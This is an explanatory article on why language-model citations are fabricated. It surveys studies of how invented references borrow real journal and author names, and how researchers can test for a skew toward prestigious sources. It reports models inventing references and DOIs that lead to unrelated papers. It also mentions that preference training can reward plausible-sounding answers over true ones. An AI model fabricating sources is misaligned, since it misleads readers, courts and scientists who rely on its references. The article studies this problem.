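# Why fabricated references tend to borrow the authority of prestigious sources

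## What it means for an invented reference to borrow authority

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce one when a user asks for sources. It usually looks like any other entry in a bibliography, and it often borrows the name of a real journal, author, news outlet or institution. Such references have turned up in government reports, court filings and scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimated that about 147,000 fabricated ones entered four large collections of papers in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in one in 277 by early 2026.

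Much of an invented reference can be real, as one example shows. In *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, Safrai and Orwig (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write a short review of their own specialty, fertility preservation in men and boys, with five references per section. One entry credited G. Shetty, M. L. Meistrich and L. I. Lipshultz with "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys: the role of the testis and potential alternatives", in *Pediatric Blood & Cancer*, volume 55, issue 3, pages 399 to 401.

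All three authors are real and work in the field, and Meistrich and Lipshultz had published together on sperm production after chemotherapy in 1989 and 1992. The journal is also real, though the entry gives no year. *Pharmacokinetics of daunorubicin and daunorubicinol in infants*, by Hempel, Relling and colleagues, appeared in volume 54 in 2010, so the entry's volume number, 55, points to 2010 or soon after. The entry ends with a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article so that readers can find it online. The DOI leads to a paper on fertility preservation with a different title and different authors. No article with the entry's title exists. Someone who recognised the authors, or who followed the link and saw a paper on the right subject, would have had some reason to stop checking.

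### How a language model comes to write one

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, learning to predict each word from the words before it. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, so the model learns which words tend to follow which. To write an answer, it picks a likely next word, adds it and repeats. This works very well for patterned details such as the order of the fields in a reference, the authors' initials, the shape of a DOI and the sort of title that suits a given journal. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the finished reference matches a real paper.

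When a model produces a reference without searching, it relies on what it retained from training, which is least reliable for facts that the training text rarely mentions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on errors for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked three models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles, with dates of 2002, 2005 and 2007, and attributed them to Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. None gave the right title or the right year, which was 2001.

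A model with retrieval searches the web or a set of documents before or while it answers, so it can copy a reference from an actual record. This helps, but the model may not search when it should, or may find an invented reference that somebody has already published. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied invented citations in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and also found one of them in the first version of a different preprint. Ansari suspects that the model had learned the entry from its training text, but a search could equally have found it. Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise in fabricated references to mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared, and suggest that the arrival of AI search tools may explain the delay.

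Preference training comes after pretraining. Human or model raters compare answers, and the developer reinforces the kind they prefer. Because people cannot rate millions of answers by hand, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions instead. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback makes models more truthful on several tests. It also cites a warning that a reward model is an imperfect proxy for truth, so training a model to score well on it can favour answers that merely sound plausible.

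### Invented works, wrong details and wrong claims

Many bad references cite real works but get some details wrong. Of the 25 references that Safrai and Orwig checked, nine were entirely correct, four cited works that do not exist, and twelve had a genuine title but something else wrong. One of these twelve cited a guide to cross-border fertility treatment from ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine. ChatGPT-4 gave the right title, journal and first two authors, then added four people who had written other papers in the field, including other ESHRE guidelines, but not this one.

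A reference can also have every bibliographic detail right and still not support the sentence it follows. Researchers who study citation call this a quotation error, and it is much older than chatbots. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% that were seriously wrong. In one case, the writers made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

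Models make the same mistake, sometimes in the same answer as an invented reference. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for evidence that antipsychotic drugs affect the thalamus, a region deep in the brain. It gave five references, which included established researchers and reputable journals. One was a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the others by author, title or journal, and their DOIs led to unrelated papers.

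Some cases fall between these kinds. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent scholars in the field. The audit counted it as hallucinated. If the test is whether the work exists, this is a real work with wrong details, yet it uses other people's reputations as plainly as any invented reference does. Zhao and colleagues would not have flagged it, because they looked for titles that do not exist.

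In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) describes a related case, the "chimeric reference", whose parts are individually plausible and come partly from real publications but together describe a publication that does not exist. The Shetty entry fits this description. So does a reference İlter found to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper. The reference had the correct preprint number, but its list of authors was invented and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title.

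Where an auditor draws these lines affects any later count of the names, and so does measurement error. The first version of İlter's audit, of 50 survey papers on language models, reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced. When İlter went back to the papers' source files, the figure fell to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. None of the 939 "phantoms" in the first version corresponded to a fabricated reference; much of the problem came from software that garbled good entries while extracting them from PDF files. A tally of the journals in that first batch would have described the journals that survey writers really cite. It would probably have shown no unusual share of prestigious journals, even if models do name them unusually often when they fabricate references.

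### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims about famous names on invented papers are easily confused, but each needs its own evidence. The first is that fabricated references use real names. The second is that they name more prestigious sources than real references do, and the third is that they do so because prestige persuades.

To show that fabricated references use real names, a researcher can check each journal, author or court they name against a register of real ones. The researcher needs no comparison group but must check each field separately. Ansari classed 66 of 100 invented NeurIPS citations as "total fabrication", which by definition means no overlap with any real work in authors, title, venue or identifiers. Yet the example with the least convincing authors, "John Smith and Jane Doe", names *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, a real journal,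 and two others name major conferences, so the 66 include references that borrow real names.

Authors are harder to check than journals, because someone with a common name like John Smith is bound to exist. Zhao and colleagues attributed a reference to a real author only if the citing paper's subject was close to that author's existing work.

Prestige skew is the tendency of fabricated references to name more prestigious sources than comparable real references do, so a list of invented references cannot establish it alone. All three answers about Kalai's dissertation named famous universities, but a successful computer scientist is rather likely to have studied at one. İlter's chimeric references move real works in both directions. One places a paper from *Nature Machine Intelligence* in *Patterns*, which most rankings put lower, and another places a paper from a conference's secondary "Findings"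 volume in the proceedings of EACL, which are arguably more prestigious. Nine such cases are too few to give a rate. Testing for prestige skew requires a large set of fabricated references, a comparable set of real ones, and one measure of prestige for both.

The claim that prestigious names appear *because* they persuade is a causal claim, and the hardest to test. Readers may well trust a reference more when it names a famous journal, even if that has nothing to do with why the model wrote it. Prestigious journals and authors also tend to be common in the reference lists models learn from, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would name them often. One test is to compare the same model before and after preference training. If the pretrained model already favors prestigious names, its raters' preferences did not create the skew. Another test is to change only the journal's name in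 an answer and see whether raters, or the reward model, score it higher. Ideally, the names compared would differ in prestige but be equally frequent in the training text.

Prestigious names might also persuade people to let a fabricated reference through. A fabricated reference in a published paper has got past at least one author and usually some reviewers; at NeurIPS, three to five reviewers read each paper. Ansari suggests that familiar names may make them less careful. If so, the invented references that reach print would carry more prestigious names than the ones models originally wrote, even if the models didn't favor such names. Samples from published papers can't distinguish this effect from a preference in the model unless they are compared with references taken straight from a model.

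### Choosing what to compare with

Most of the difficulty in measuring prestige skew is in establishing the baseline, which is how often real citations name prestigious sources. Suppose a field has 500 journals, and ten leading ones receive 30% of its real citations. A researcher gathers 1,000 fabricated references in that field and finds that 300 of them name one of the ten. These references borrow the journals' names but show no prestige skew, because scientists cite those ten journals just as often.

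Under a uniform draw, in which every journal has an equal chance, ten journals out of 500 would get 2% of the references, or 20, and the same 300 would look like a fifteenfold preference for prestige. That apparent preference comes entirely from scientists citing journals unevenly. If the researcher had found 450 references to the leading ten, the references would be skewed, at one and a half times the real rate, but compared with a uniform draw the skew would appear to be more than twenty-two times.

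A matched baseline consists of real references from the same field and period. Leading journals may take a larger share of citations in one discipline than in another. If models invent references mostly in the first, a comparison with science as a whole would make a difference between disciplines look like a bias in the models. Zhao and colleagues compared the authors credited in fabricated references with those in real citations from the same month and field. Even before ChatGPT existed, some references had no match in the databases because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level as fabrication. A baseline of real references from the same papers as the fabricated ones could contain some of the bias it is meant to detect, because a model may have suggested the real ones too.

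Prestige has no single measure. For journals, researchers often use the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive. Baethge and Jergas used it and found somewhat fewer quotation errors in higher-ranked journals. Zhao and colleagues measured authors' prestige by how much they had published and how often others had cited them. Neither approach suits a newspaper or a court, whose standing rests on public reputation.

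These measures can disagree about the same entry. Few people other than fertility specialists would recognise the three names on the Shetty reference. *Pediatric Blood & Cancer* is a respectable specialist journal, but far less famous than *Nature* or *The Lancet*. A study that ranked authors by citations might count the entry as evidence of a prestige skew, while one that ranked journals might count it as evidence against, and both would be correct by their own measure.

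## Which journals and publishers invented references name

Language models nearly always attribute the articles they invent to real journals. Walters and Wilder (2023) found this in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which tested models that are now several generations old. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy, and asked for at least five scholarly sources in each. They searched for all 636 works cited in the 84 papers and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

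They treated a work as real if they could find one with much the same title and authors, so a genuine article credited to the wrong journal counted as an error, not a fabrication. When an article seemed not to exist, they also looked through the cited journal issue. Then they recorded whether the journal, publisher or edited book cited for each fabricated work was real.

For both models, only 2% of the fabricated articles (about three of 139) named a journal that does not exist. None of the nearly 30 fabricated books named an invented publisher. But in 57% of GPT-3.5's fabricated chapters (four of seven) and 19% of GPT-4's (three of 16), the model had invented the book as well as the chapter. These numbers are small, but the gap between seven invented books among 23 chapters and three invented journals among 139 articles is too wide to put down to chance.

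The contrast probably arises because journal names occur far more often in a model's training text than the titles of edited books. A journal's name appears on every article it publishes and in every reference to one, so even a modest journal's name can appear thousands of times. An edited book may have only a dozen chapters, which hardly anyone cites. A model generating a journal reference can therefore use one of the many names it has learned. For a book about the origins of purgatory, another of the 42 topics, it may have learned no title that fits, so it makes one up, as it did for the chapter.

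This explanation doesn't depend on the journals being famous, and some were not. At least two of GPT-3.5's fabricated references named journals whose publishers appear on a list of suspected predatory publishers. Predatory publishers charge authors to publish and do little of the reviewing they advertise.

Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, found a similar pattern in medicine. In February 2023 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 20 medical questions and, after each answer, whether it had references. Of the 59 references they checked, 41 were fabricated. Of those 41, 29 (71%) named a known journal, website or manuscript repository and gave a plausible year, volume and page range, but the pages belonged to another article. That share is well below Walters and Wilder's 98%. However, the test was stricter because it required a suitable format as well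 as a real venue, so the remaining 12 did not necessarily name invented journals.

An invented reference can name quite a specialised journal. Eysenbach (2023) interviewed ChatGPT for *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in *JMIR Medical Education*, and the chatbot cited a review of mobile apps that had supposedly appeared in the same journal. The two DOIs it gave belonged to the right publisher but led to unrelated articles, one in *JMIR Medical Education* and the other in a sister journal.

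### Newer models and larger tests

DOIs of this kind are still common. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about three mental disorders in June 2025, asking for at least 20 peer-reviewed sources in each. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 references and gave DOIs for 33 of those 35. Twelve of the DOIs didn't work, but 21 led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A DOI begins with a prefix that belongs to a particular publisher, and the rest often contains an abbreviation of the journal's name and a running number. A made-up DOI that follows this pattern therefore has a fair chance of leading to something the publisher really issued.

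Three much larger tests followed in 2026. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for references in 40 fields of computer science. The models had to supply 10, 20 or 30 at a time, each with an author, title, venue and year. The researchers searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title, and called a reference invalid if nothing they found was more than 90% similar. When they checked 400 of the invalid references by hand, they agreed with the software on 392.

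In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5. Naser asked them for either the most important papers or recent advances on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models answered without searching.

The third test dates from September, and its 26 models span the longest period. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked every model to supply the missing one without web search. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated.

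| Study | Models and release dates | References | Share counted as fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) | 636 | 55% and 18% |
| Gravel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (2022) | 59 | 69% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 176 | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, December 2024 to September 2025 | 331,809 | 14% to 95%; 50% overall |
| Naser | 10 models, 2024 to early 2026 | 69,557 | 11% to 57%; 42% overall |
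| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, March 2023 to May 2026 | 24,518 responses | 10% to 98%; 55% overall |

These rates do not form a trend, because the later tests include many small models and set different tasks. Within the biomedical test, the five models released in 2026 did better than the rest but still fabricated 35.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in more than half of its responses. When it did give one, 21.3% were fabricated. When Xu and colleagues turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average rate hardly changed, from 52.7% to 54.8%. However, they reached the models through a third-party service, which may not have activated each developer's own search tools.

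Models get journals right much more often than authors. Among the references in the biomedical test that led to a real paper, 97.1% had the right journal, but only 51.7% had the full list of authors right. This fits with Walters and Wilder's finding three years earlier that a model can usually supply a real journal whether or not the article exists.

### How real papers end up counted as fabrications

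To find out which journals fabricated references name most often, researchers need a set that contains only fabricated references. Naser's results show how easily real ones can be included by mistake.

Naser compared each reference with the closest records in three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted every reference below 80 as hallucinated in the headline rates. A traceable reference to a real paper can fall below 80 if it omits the subtitle. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so a reference that gives six of a title's twelve words earns 30 of the 60 points. Even with the right authors and year, it scores 70 and is counted as a hallucination.

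Many invented references seem to be distorted versions of real ones. Naser sorted the 29,028 references that scored below 80 into four grades of distortion. The largest grade, at 58.3%, scored from 65 to 79, and Naser labelled it "probable real". Another 31% scored from 50 to 64 and were "near misses", or corrupted versions of real titles. A further 4.7% scored from 30 to 49 and were "distant chimeras", which resembled real work only loosely. Only 6.0% scored below 30 and counted as outright fabrications.

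To check this, Naser used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look up 75 references from the top grade on the web, and it classified 71 as genuine. So most of the references in the headline rates were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. With a threshold of 65, the rates for individual models fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate drops from 41.7% to 17.4%. Kimi K2.5 also replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the worst model.

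The lower figure may make the models look more reliable than they are. Naser gives a rate of 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for important ones. Both are above the overall rate, so another group of references must have lowered it, probably those from prompts that gave the models a list of real papers and asked them to choose five. Those prompts reveal little about what a model invents, because the model only had to pick titles from the list.

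The "near misses" are also ambiguous. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers and seldom invent new ones, but a well-made invention would also share many words with some title in a database of millions. Gravel and colleagues found a fabricated paper called "Haloperidol in critically ill patients with delirium: a randomized, placebo-controlled trial", and any trial of haloperidol for delirium would have a similar title. A score based on shared words cannot distinguish a distorted version of one paper from a title composed from the field's vocabulary.

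Real papers mistaken for fabrications would distort a count of journals here, as they would have in the first version of İlter's audit. Xu and colleagues found the same mistitled reference, to a method called AugMix, in 16 published papers. The work is real and appeared at ICLR, a leading AI conference. The wrong title may come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site that hosts the conference's papers. A tally of venues that included such errors would count 16 fabrications for ICLR. The problem would be far larger in Naser's data, which has about 17,000 probably real papers mixed in. Half of the prompts for references from memory were for the most important papers on a topic, which leading journals are rather likely to have published, so the tally could show a skew toward prestigious journals even if the true fabrications had none.

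### Are the journals unusually prestigious?

Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that models build fake references from real authors, plausible titles and "prestigious venue names", such as NeurIPS. They do not test this claim. They break down their results by model, field, year of publication and number of references requested, but not by venue, although every reference had to include one.

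Their data would be hard to use for this purpose anyway, because they instructed the models to concentrate on "authoritative journals, conferences, and publication platforms in the field". A model that followed this instruction would name leading venues more often than usual, and nobody could tell how much of the skew came from the model and how much from the prompt. Gravel and colleagues' question suits the test better because it only asked for references. So does the biomedical task, where the surrounding passage, not the prompt, determines what kind of paper belongs in the gap.

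NeurIPS is also a poor example of prestige because it is so large. Xu and colleagues counted 20,387 NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025 and 702 from NDSS, a leading computer security conference, so real papers are bound to cite NeurIPS far more often.

The matched comparison by Zhao, Wang and colleagues comes closest to a proper test, but it looks at the people credited. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* lists seven outcomes for the comparison, all of which describe the authors or the size and seniority of the team. Zhao and colleagues do measure a journal's standing, using the share of its papers that reach the top tenth of their field and year by citations. However, they apply this measure to the journals that published the papers containing fabricated references, not to the journals those references name.

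One of their precautions would also bias a count of the journals that invented references name. In PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, many unmatched references turned out to be genuine articles from non-English journals. To avoid counting these as fabrications, the researchers dropped every reference to a venue that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This is sensible for estimating how many references are fabricated, but it also removes references to newly invented journals, which would have no earlier appearances. Those references are the strongest evidence against a skew toward prestigious journals.

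The question should be easier to answer in economics, since economists broadly agree on the top five general journals. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature* classification. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, and GPT-4 did only slightly better. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) explains that the team ran the same prompts again in spring 2025, and the title of their new paper states that the problem persists in models with web access. Someone could count how many fabricated references in either set of answers name one of the five journals and compare that with real references on the same topics, but no one seems to have published such a count in economics or any other field.

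In medicine, as elsewhere, invented references should be compared with real ones on the same topics. Gravel and colleagues remark that ChatGPT seemed to "put the best of everything in a single reference", with established authors, an ideal title and a relevant journal. But they took their questions from 20 recent papers in the *BMJ*, *CMAJ*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Leading general journals tend to publish on such questions, so real references about them would often name the same journals. The fairest baseline would be the reference lists of those 20 papers.

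Small samples are another obstacle. Suppose the leading journals receive 10% of real citations on Walters and Wilder's topics. About 14 of the 139 fabricated articles in their study would then be expected to name one of these journals, but chance could easily produce anything from 7 to 21. A skew would show clearly only if models named leading journals at more than one and a half times the normal rate. The 2026 tests are large enough to detect a much smaller skew. Naser has also released the full set of references, so a first count could be made without a new experiment by carefully removing the real papers.

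### Obscure venues, and real papers in the wrong journal

Individual cases point both ways. Xu and colleagues also searched 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences in AI and computer security and confirmed 603 references that they could not trace to any work. One, in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, credits "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" to Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. The researchers took the bland names and plausible-sounding journal as clear signs of a language model. The journal's title is so generic that some publisher may have used it, but it certainly isn't one of the field's prestigious journals. A model biased toward prestigious sources could have produced *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, which is about as obvious a choice and far better known.

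Another untraceable reference names a real but modest journal, *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*, with volume and page numbers that don't match it. A third cites a paper from OSDI, one of the most respected conferences on computer systems, but the proceedings contain no such paper. The mistake was probably a person's, because the reference appeared at a conference in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. People also attach famous venues to papers that don't exist, and counting without allowing for this would attribute some human errors to models.

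Models may sometimes get the wording of a venue slightly wrong. In Naser's statistical model, which used only the text of each reference, journal names with longer words tended to go with hallucinated references. Naser suggests that fabricated names may contain filler, but abbreviations could produce the same pattern if models shorten the names of journals in references they know well and write out the others in full. The evidence is also weak because most of the "hallucinated" references in this analysis were probably real.

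Real papers that models put in the wrong journal might provide a cleaner test, because the journal cited can be compared with the one where the paper appeared. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a citation found by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist known for exposing fraudulent papers. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, and it named *Nature* as the journal. That is close to the largest possible rise in prestige, but a journalist would be likely to choose such an extreme example, and İlter's chimeric references include one that moves a paper to a less prestigious journal.

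In the biomedical test, models named the wrong journal for 2.9% of the 7,581 references that led to a real paper, and for 32.3% of another 2,948 that had a real title but no working identifier. For each of these nearly 1,200 errors, a researcher could check whether the journal named ranks above or below the true one. An even split could still reflect a prestige skew, because if the papers that models remember come mostly from leading journals, random errors would usually name lower-ranked ones.

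## Which researchers invented references credit

Authors are the only part of a fabricated reference whose prestige researchers have compared with a proper baseline. Zhao and colleagues did this in their audit of 2.5 million papers, using references from arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Names in fabricated references were less likely than names in real ones to belong to a traceable researcher, but the researchers the team could trace had published unusually many papers. Both results depend on how the team identified fabricated references and matched names to researchers.

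### How Zhao and colleagues isolated the fabrications

The audit covers papers from January 2020 to August 2025 and checks only whether each cited title exists. Zhao and colleagues set aside the 18.2% of references that gave no title and looked up the rest in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open databases of scholarly work. A title counted as found if it differed from a recorded one by no more than three characters or by a small share of its length, or if it formed the beginning or end of a longer title. References that left out a subtitle therefore passed, though they often would have failed under Naser's scoring. This step matched 95.1% of references.

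Many of the remaining references were news articles or reports, or had titles that software had extracted wrongly. The team used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic items and extract the titles again, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Then they searched Google Scholar. It creates entries from reference lists as well as from papers, so an invented work can get an entry from the paper that cites it. If a title appeared only in other papers' references, the team therefore required at least three appearances to count it as real.

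Zhao and colleagues count only the rise in still-unmatched titles since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as fabrication. That rise came to 0.39% of references on arXiv by August 2025.

This method cannot identify which unmatched references are fabricated, so Zhao and colleagues assign each one a probability by dividing the rise in the unmatched rate since the third quarter of 2022 by the current rate. If 0.3% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.7% have none now, the probability is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or 57%. To check these estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The estimated share of fabricated references fell within the margin of error in all four.

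The probabilities then go into a regression, which in simplified form is

y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is a characteristic of the reference, such as how much its authors have published, while γ and δ adjust for field and date. The probability that the reference is fabricated is p, and the probability that it is an ordinary error is q. These sum to one for an unmatched reference and are both zero for a matched one. So β estimates how fabricated references differ from matched ones, and θ does the same for ordinary errors.

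Unmatched references from before ChatGPT are all ordinary errors, so they show which authors such errors tend to involve. Suppose those authors have 20 papers each on average, and the average among unmatched references later rises to 26, when 60% of them are fabricated. The authors named in the fabricated references must then average 30 papers, because 40% of 20 plus 60% of 30 is 26. This calculation is wrong if ordinary errors began to involve different authors after 2022.

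### Fewer traceable authors, but more prolific ones

To identify the people credited, the team took names from arXiv references, dropped middle names and excluded anyone listed only by initials. They collected every Semantic Scholar paper under each name, then kept only those close in subject to the citing paper. They measured closeness with SPECTER2, a model that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. A name counted as identified if at least one paper was close enough. For comparison, they paired each unmatched reference with a matched one from a paper in the same month and subfield that had the same number of references and no unmatched titles.

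Authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match any real profile. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that invented titles often come with invented names. The authors who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The comparison uses logarithms, which limits the influence of a few extremely famous people. The publication gap is equivalent to that between an author with 20 papers and one with 34, who is well established but not necessarily famous.

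The two percentages imply about 6% fewer citations per paper, so these authors stand out for how much they have published. If models favored eminent researchers over merely prolific ones, citations per paper would probably have risen too. A simpler explanation, that models reproduce the names that appear on the most papers, fits the result at least as well.

Fabricated references also credit more men. The share of authors with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%. Software inferred gender from first names, and Zhao and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Some of the difference may arise because fabricated references favor prolific authors, if men are overrepresented among them.

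Fabricated references also list smaller teams than real ones, with the names in a less conventional order. In many sciences, the junior researcher who did most of the work comes first and the senior researcher who supervised it comes last, so the last author has usually published more than the first. This pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in fabricated references. A model would produce such lists if it strung together plausible names for a subject without information about who supervised whom.

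### Whether the matching could create the result

Authors named in real references are easier to match than those named in fabricated ones. The paper that a real reference cites is usually in Semantic Scholar under its author's name, and usually on a subject close to the citing paper's, so even someone who has published nothing else will match. An invented reference has no such paper, so its author can match only through other work. The more papers that person has written, the better the chance that one is close enough to the citing paper's subject.

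The effect could be large. If a model credited two real researchers equally often, one with a single paper and one with 30, and each paper had a 5% chance of being close to the citing paper, the first researcher would match 5% of the time and the second 79%. Nearly all the matches would be to the prolific researcher, even though the model credited both equally often. The same effect would lower the match rate, so some unmatched names may belong to real people who have published little.

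The match rate roughly limits how large this distortion can be. Suppose every unmatched name belonged to a real author with only one paper. Leaving those authors out would raise the typical publication count of the others by 69% only if the typical author in real references had more than six papers. Many active researchers do, so the matching could in principle explain the whole difference. But some of the unmatched names must be invented, which lowers the limit.

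In the supplement, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with distance cut-offs of 11 and 12 instead of 11.5, and the results barely changed. This does not resolve the problem, because at any of these cut-offs a real reference still has its own paper to match, unlike an invented one. A better check would be to remove the cited paper from each real author's record before matching.

The coefficient θ in their regression offers another check, but Zhao and colleagues report results only for β. θ measures whether authors credited in unmatched references already looked unusually prolific before ChatGPT. Many of those references cited real papers missing from the databases, so their authors also could be matched only through other work. If they looked unusually prolific too, the matching would explain at least part of the gap.

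Common names are a separate problem. Because the team collected papers by name, a machine learning researcher called Wei Zhang would be credited with the work of every Wei Zhang in the field, even after filtering by subject. This affects real references too, so it creates a bias only if fabricated ones use common names more often.

Invented references may well credit the same few names repeatedly, because models reuse names when they invent people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for biographies of fictional experts, with 30 prompts for each version. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. The prompts requested fiction rather than references, but similar habits could affect both. A search for a rare name like Aris Thorne would usually find no match, whereas Marcus Chen, another name Claude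 often uses, could match papers by several people and look like one productive scientist.

Invented researchers can even acquire their own profiles. Brzozowski and Chung found two papers in Semantic Scholar under Elara Voss, a name that GPT models often generate. They also found 1,655 records with fictitious journals and false dates on Zenodo, an open repository. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in these records. Nearly all of them date from March and April 2026, too late to have affected Zhao and colleagues' data, but anyone repeating the study would have to exclude them.

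Some of the lean toward prolific authors is probably real, but 68.8% may well overstate it. The papers containing fabricated references came from less experienced teams, whose last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those of similar arXiv papers. Newcomers may ask models broader questions, and the best-known names in a field are a natural answer to those. The comparison references did not come from equally inexperienced authors. But Zhao and colleagues found that valid references in the same papers also lean toward prolific authors, and the missing-paper problem cannot explain that, because the cited papers exist.

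### What hand-checked collections add

Collections that people have checked one reference at a time are much smaller, but they show the credited names. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found the 100 invented NeurIPS citations by scanning 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. Ansari, working alone, classified 66 of them as "total fabrications". Another 27 mixed real and false details, four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders (one credited "Firstname Lastname and Others"), and one had a plausible title in a suitable field.

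Recognisable people appear mostly outside the largest group. One reference lists nine researchers, including Mario Paolone and Vijay Vittal, who published a paper together in 2020, but it gives the wrong title, volume and pages. Another credits a paper on few-shot learning to a team including Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, both well known in AI, but its preprint number belongs to a paper by other people. The reference with the plausible title names "Nanda, N.", presumably Neel Nanda, who is known for studying the inner workings of language models. Even if every reference outside the total fabrications and placeholders named a real expert, there would be only 32 such references out of 100. The true number is probably lower, because the mixed group can include real titles with invented authors.

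These proportions are hard to reconcile with those from arXiv. If every author in real references matched a profile, a 22.2% drop would still leave about 78% of the names in fabricated references matching one, yet Ansari treats two-thirds of the NeurIPS references as having invented authors. Common names could explain much of the discrepancy. One of the total fabrications lists Zhipeng Zhang, Chang Liu, Shihan Wu and Yan Zhao. Ansari doesn't describe searching for each person, and an automated search would very likely find a Chang Liu who works on computer vision. It is debatable whether that counts as borrowing someone's name, because the model may have had no particular Chang Liu in its training text to copy.

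Generic and eminent names also appear side by side in a larger audit of language-technology conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted about 742,000 citations from 17,842 papers presented at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. They narrowed these to 4,104 suspicious citations in 2,950 papers and checked them by hand. They found invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

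One of their examples credits a paper to "Y. Zhang and Others". Another credits a paper on AI for language learning to Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, three established researchers in the field, but links to an unrelated paper by other people. Wei Xu is also a very common name, so a search for it would probably mix her papers with those of several namesakes. A third example, credited to "Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar, and Lin Yang", had an entry in Google Scholar although no such paper exists. An author could have copied it from there without using a chatbot.

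Sakai and colleagues counted the papers that contained invented references, not the names those references credited, and they stopped checking a paper once they had found one. But they list an example from each of the 295 affected papers, so someone could look up the credited authors and work out how many are real, how many work on the subject and how many are prominent.

### Real papers credited to the wrong people

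Some fabricated references credit the wrong researchers for real work, which a search for missing titles would overlook. *Testing Our Foundations* examined references in computing-education papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 with fabricated details, spread across 14 papers. Thirteen cited works that do not exist. The other 17 cited real titles with at least some false authors, though seven of those had at least one author right.

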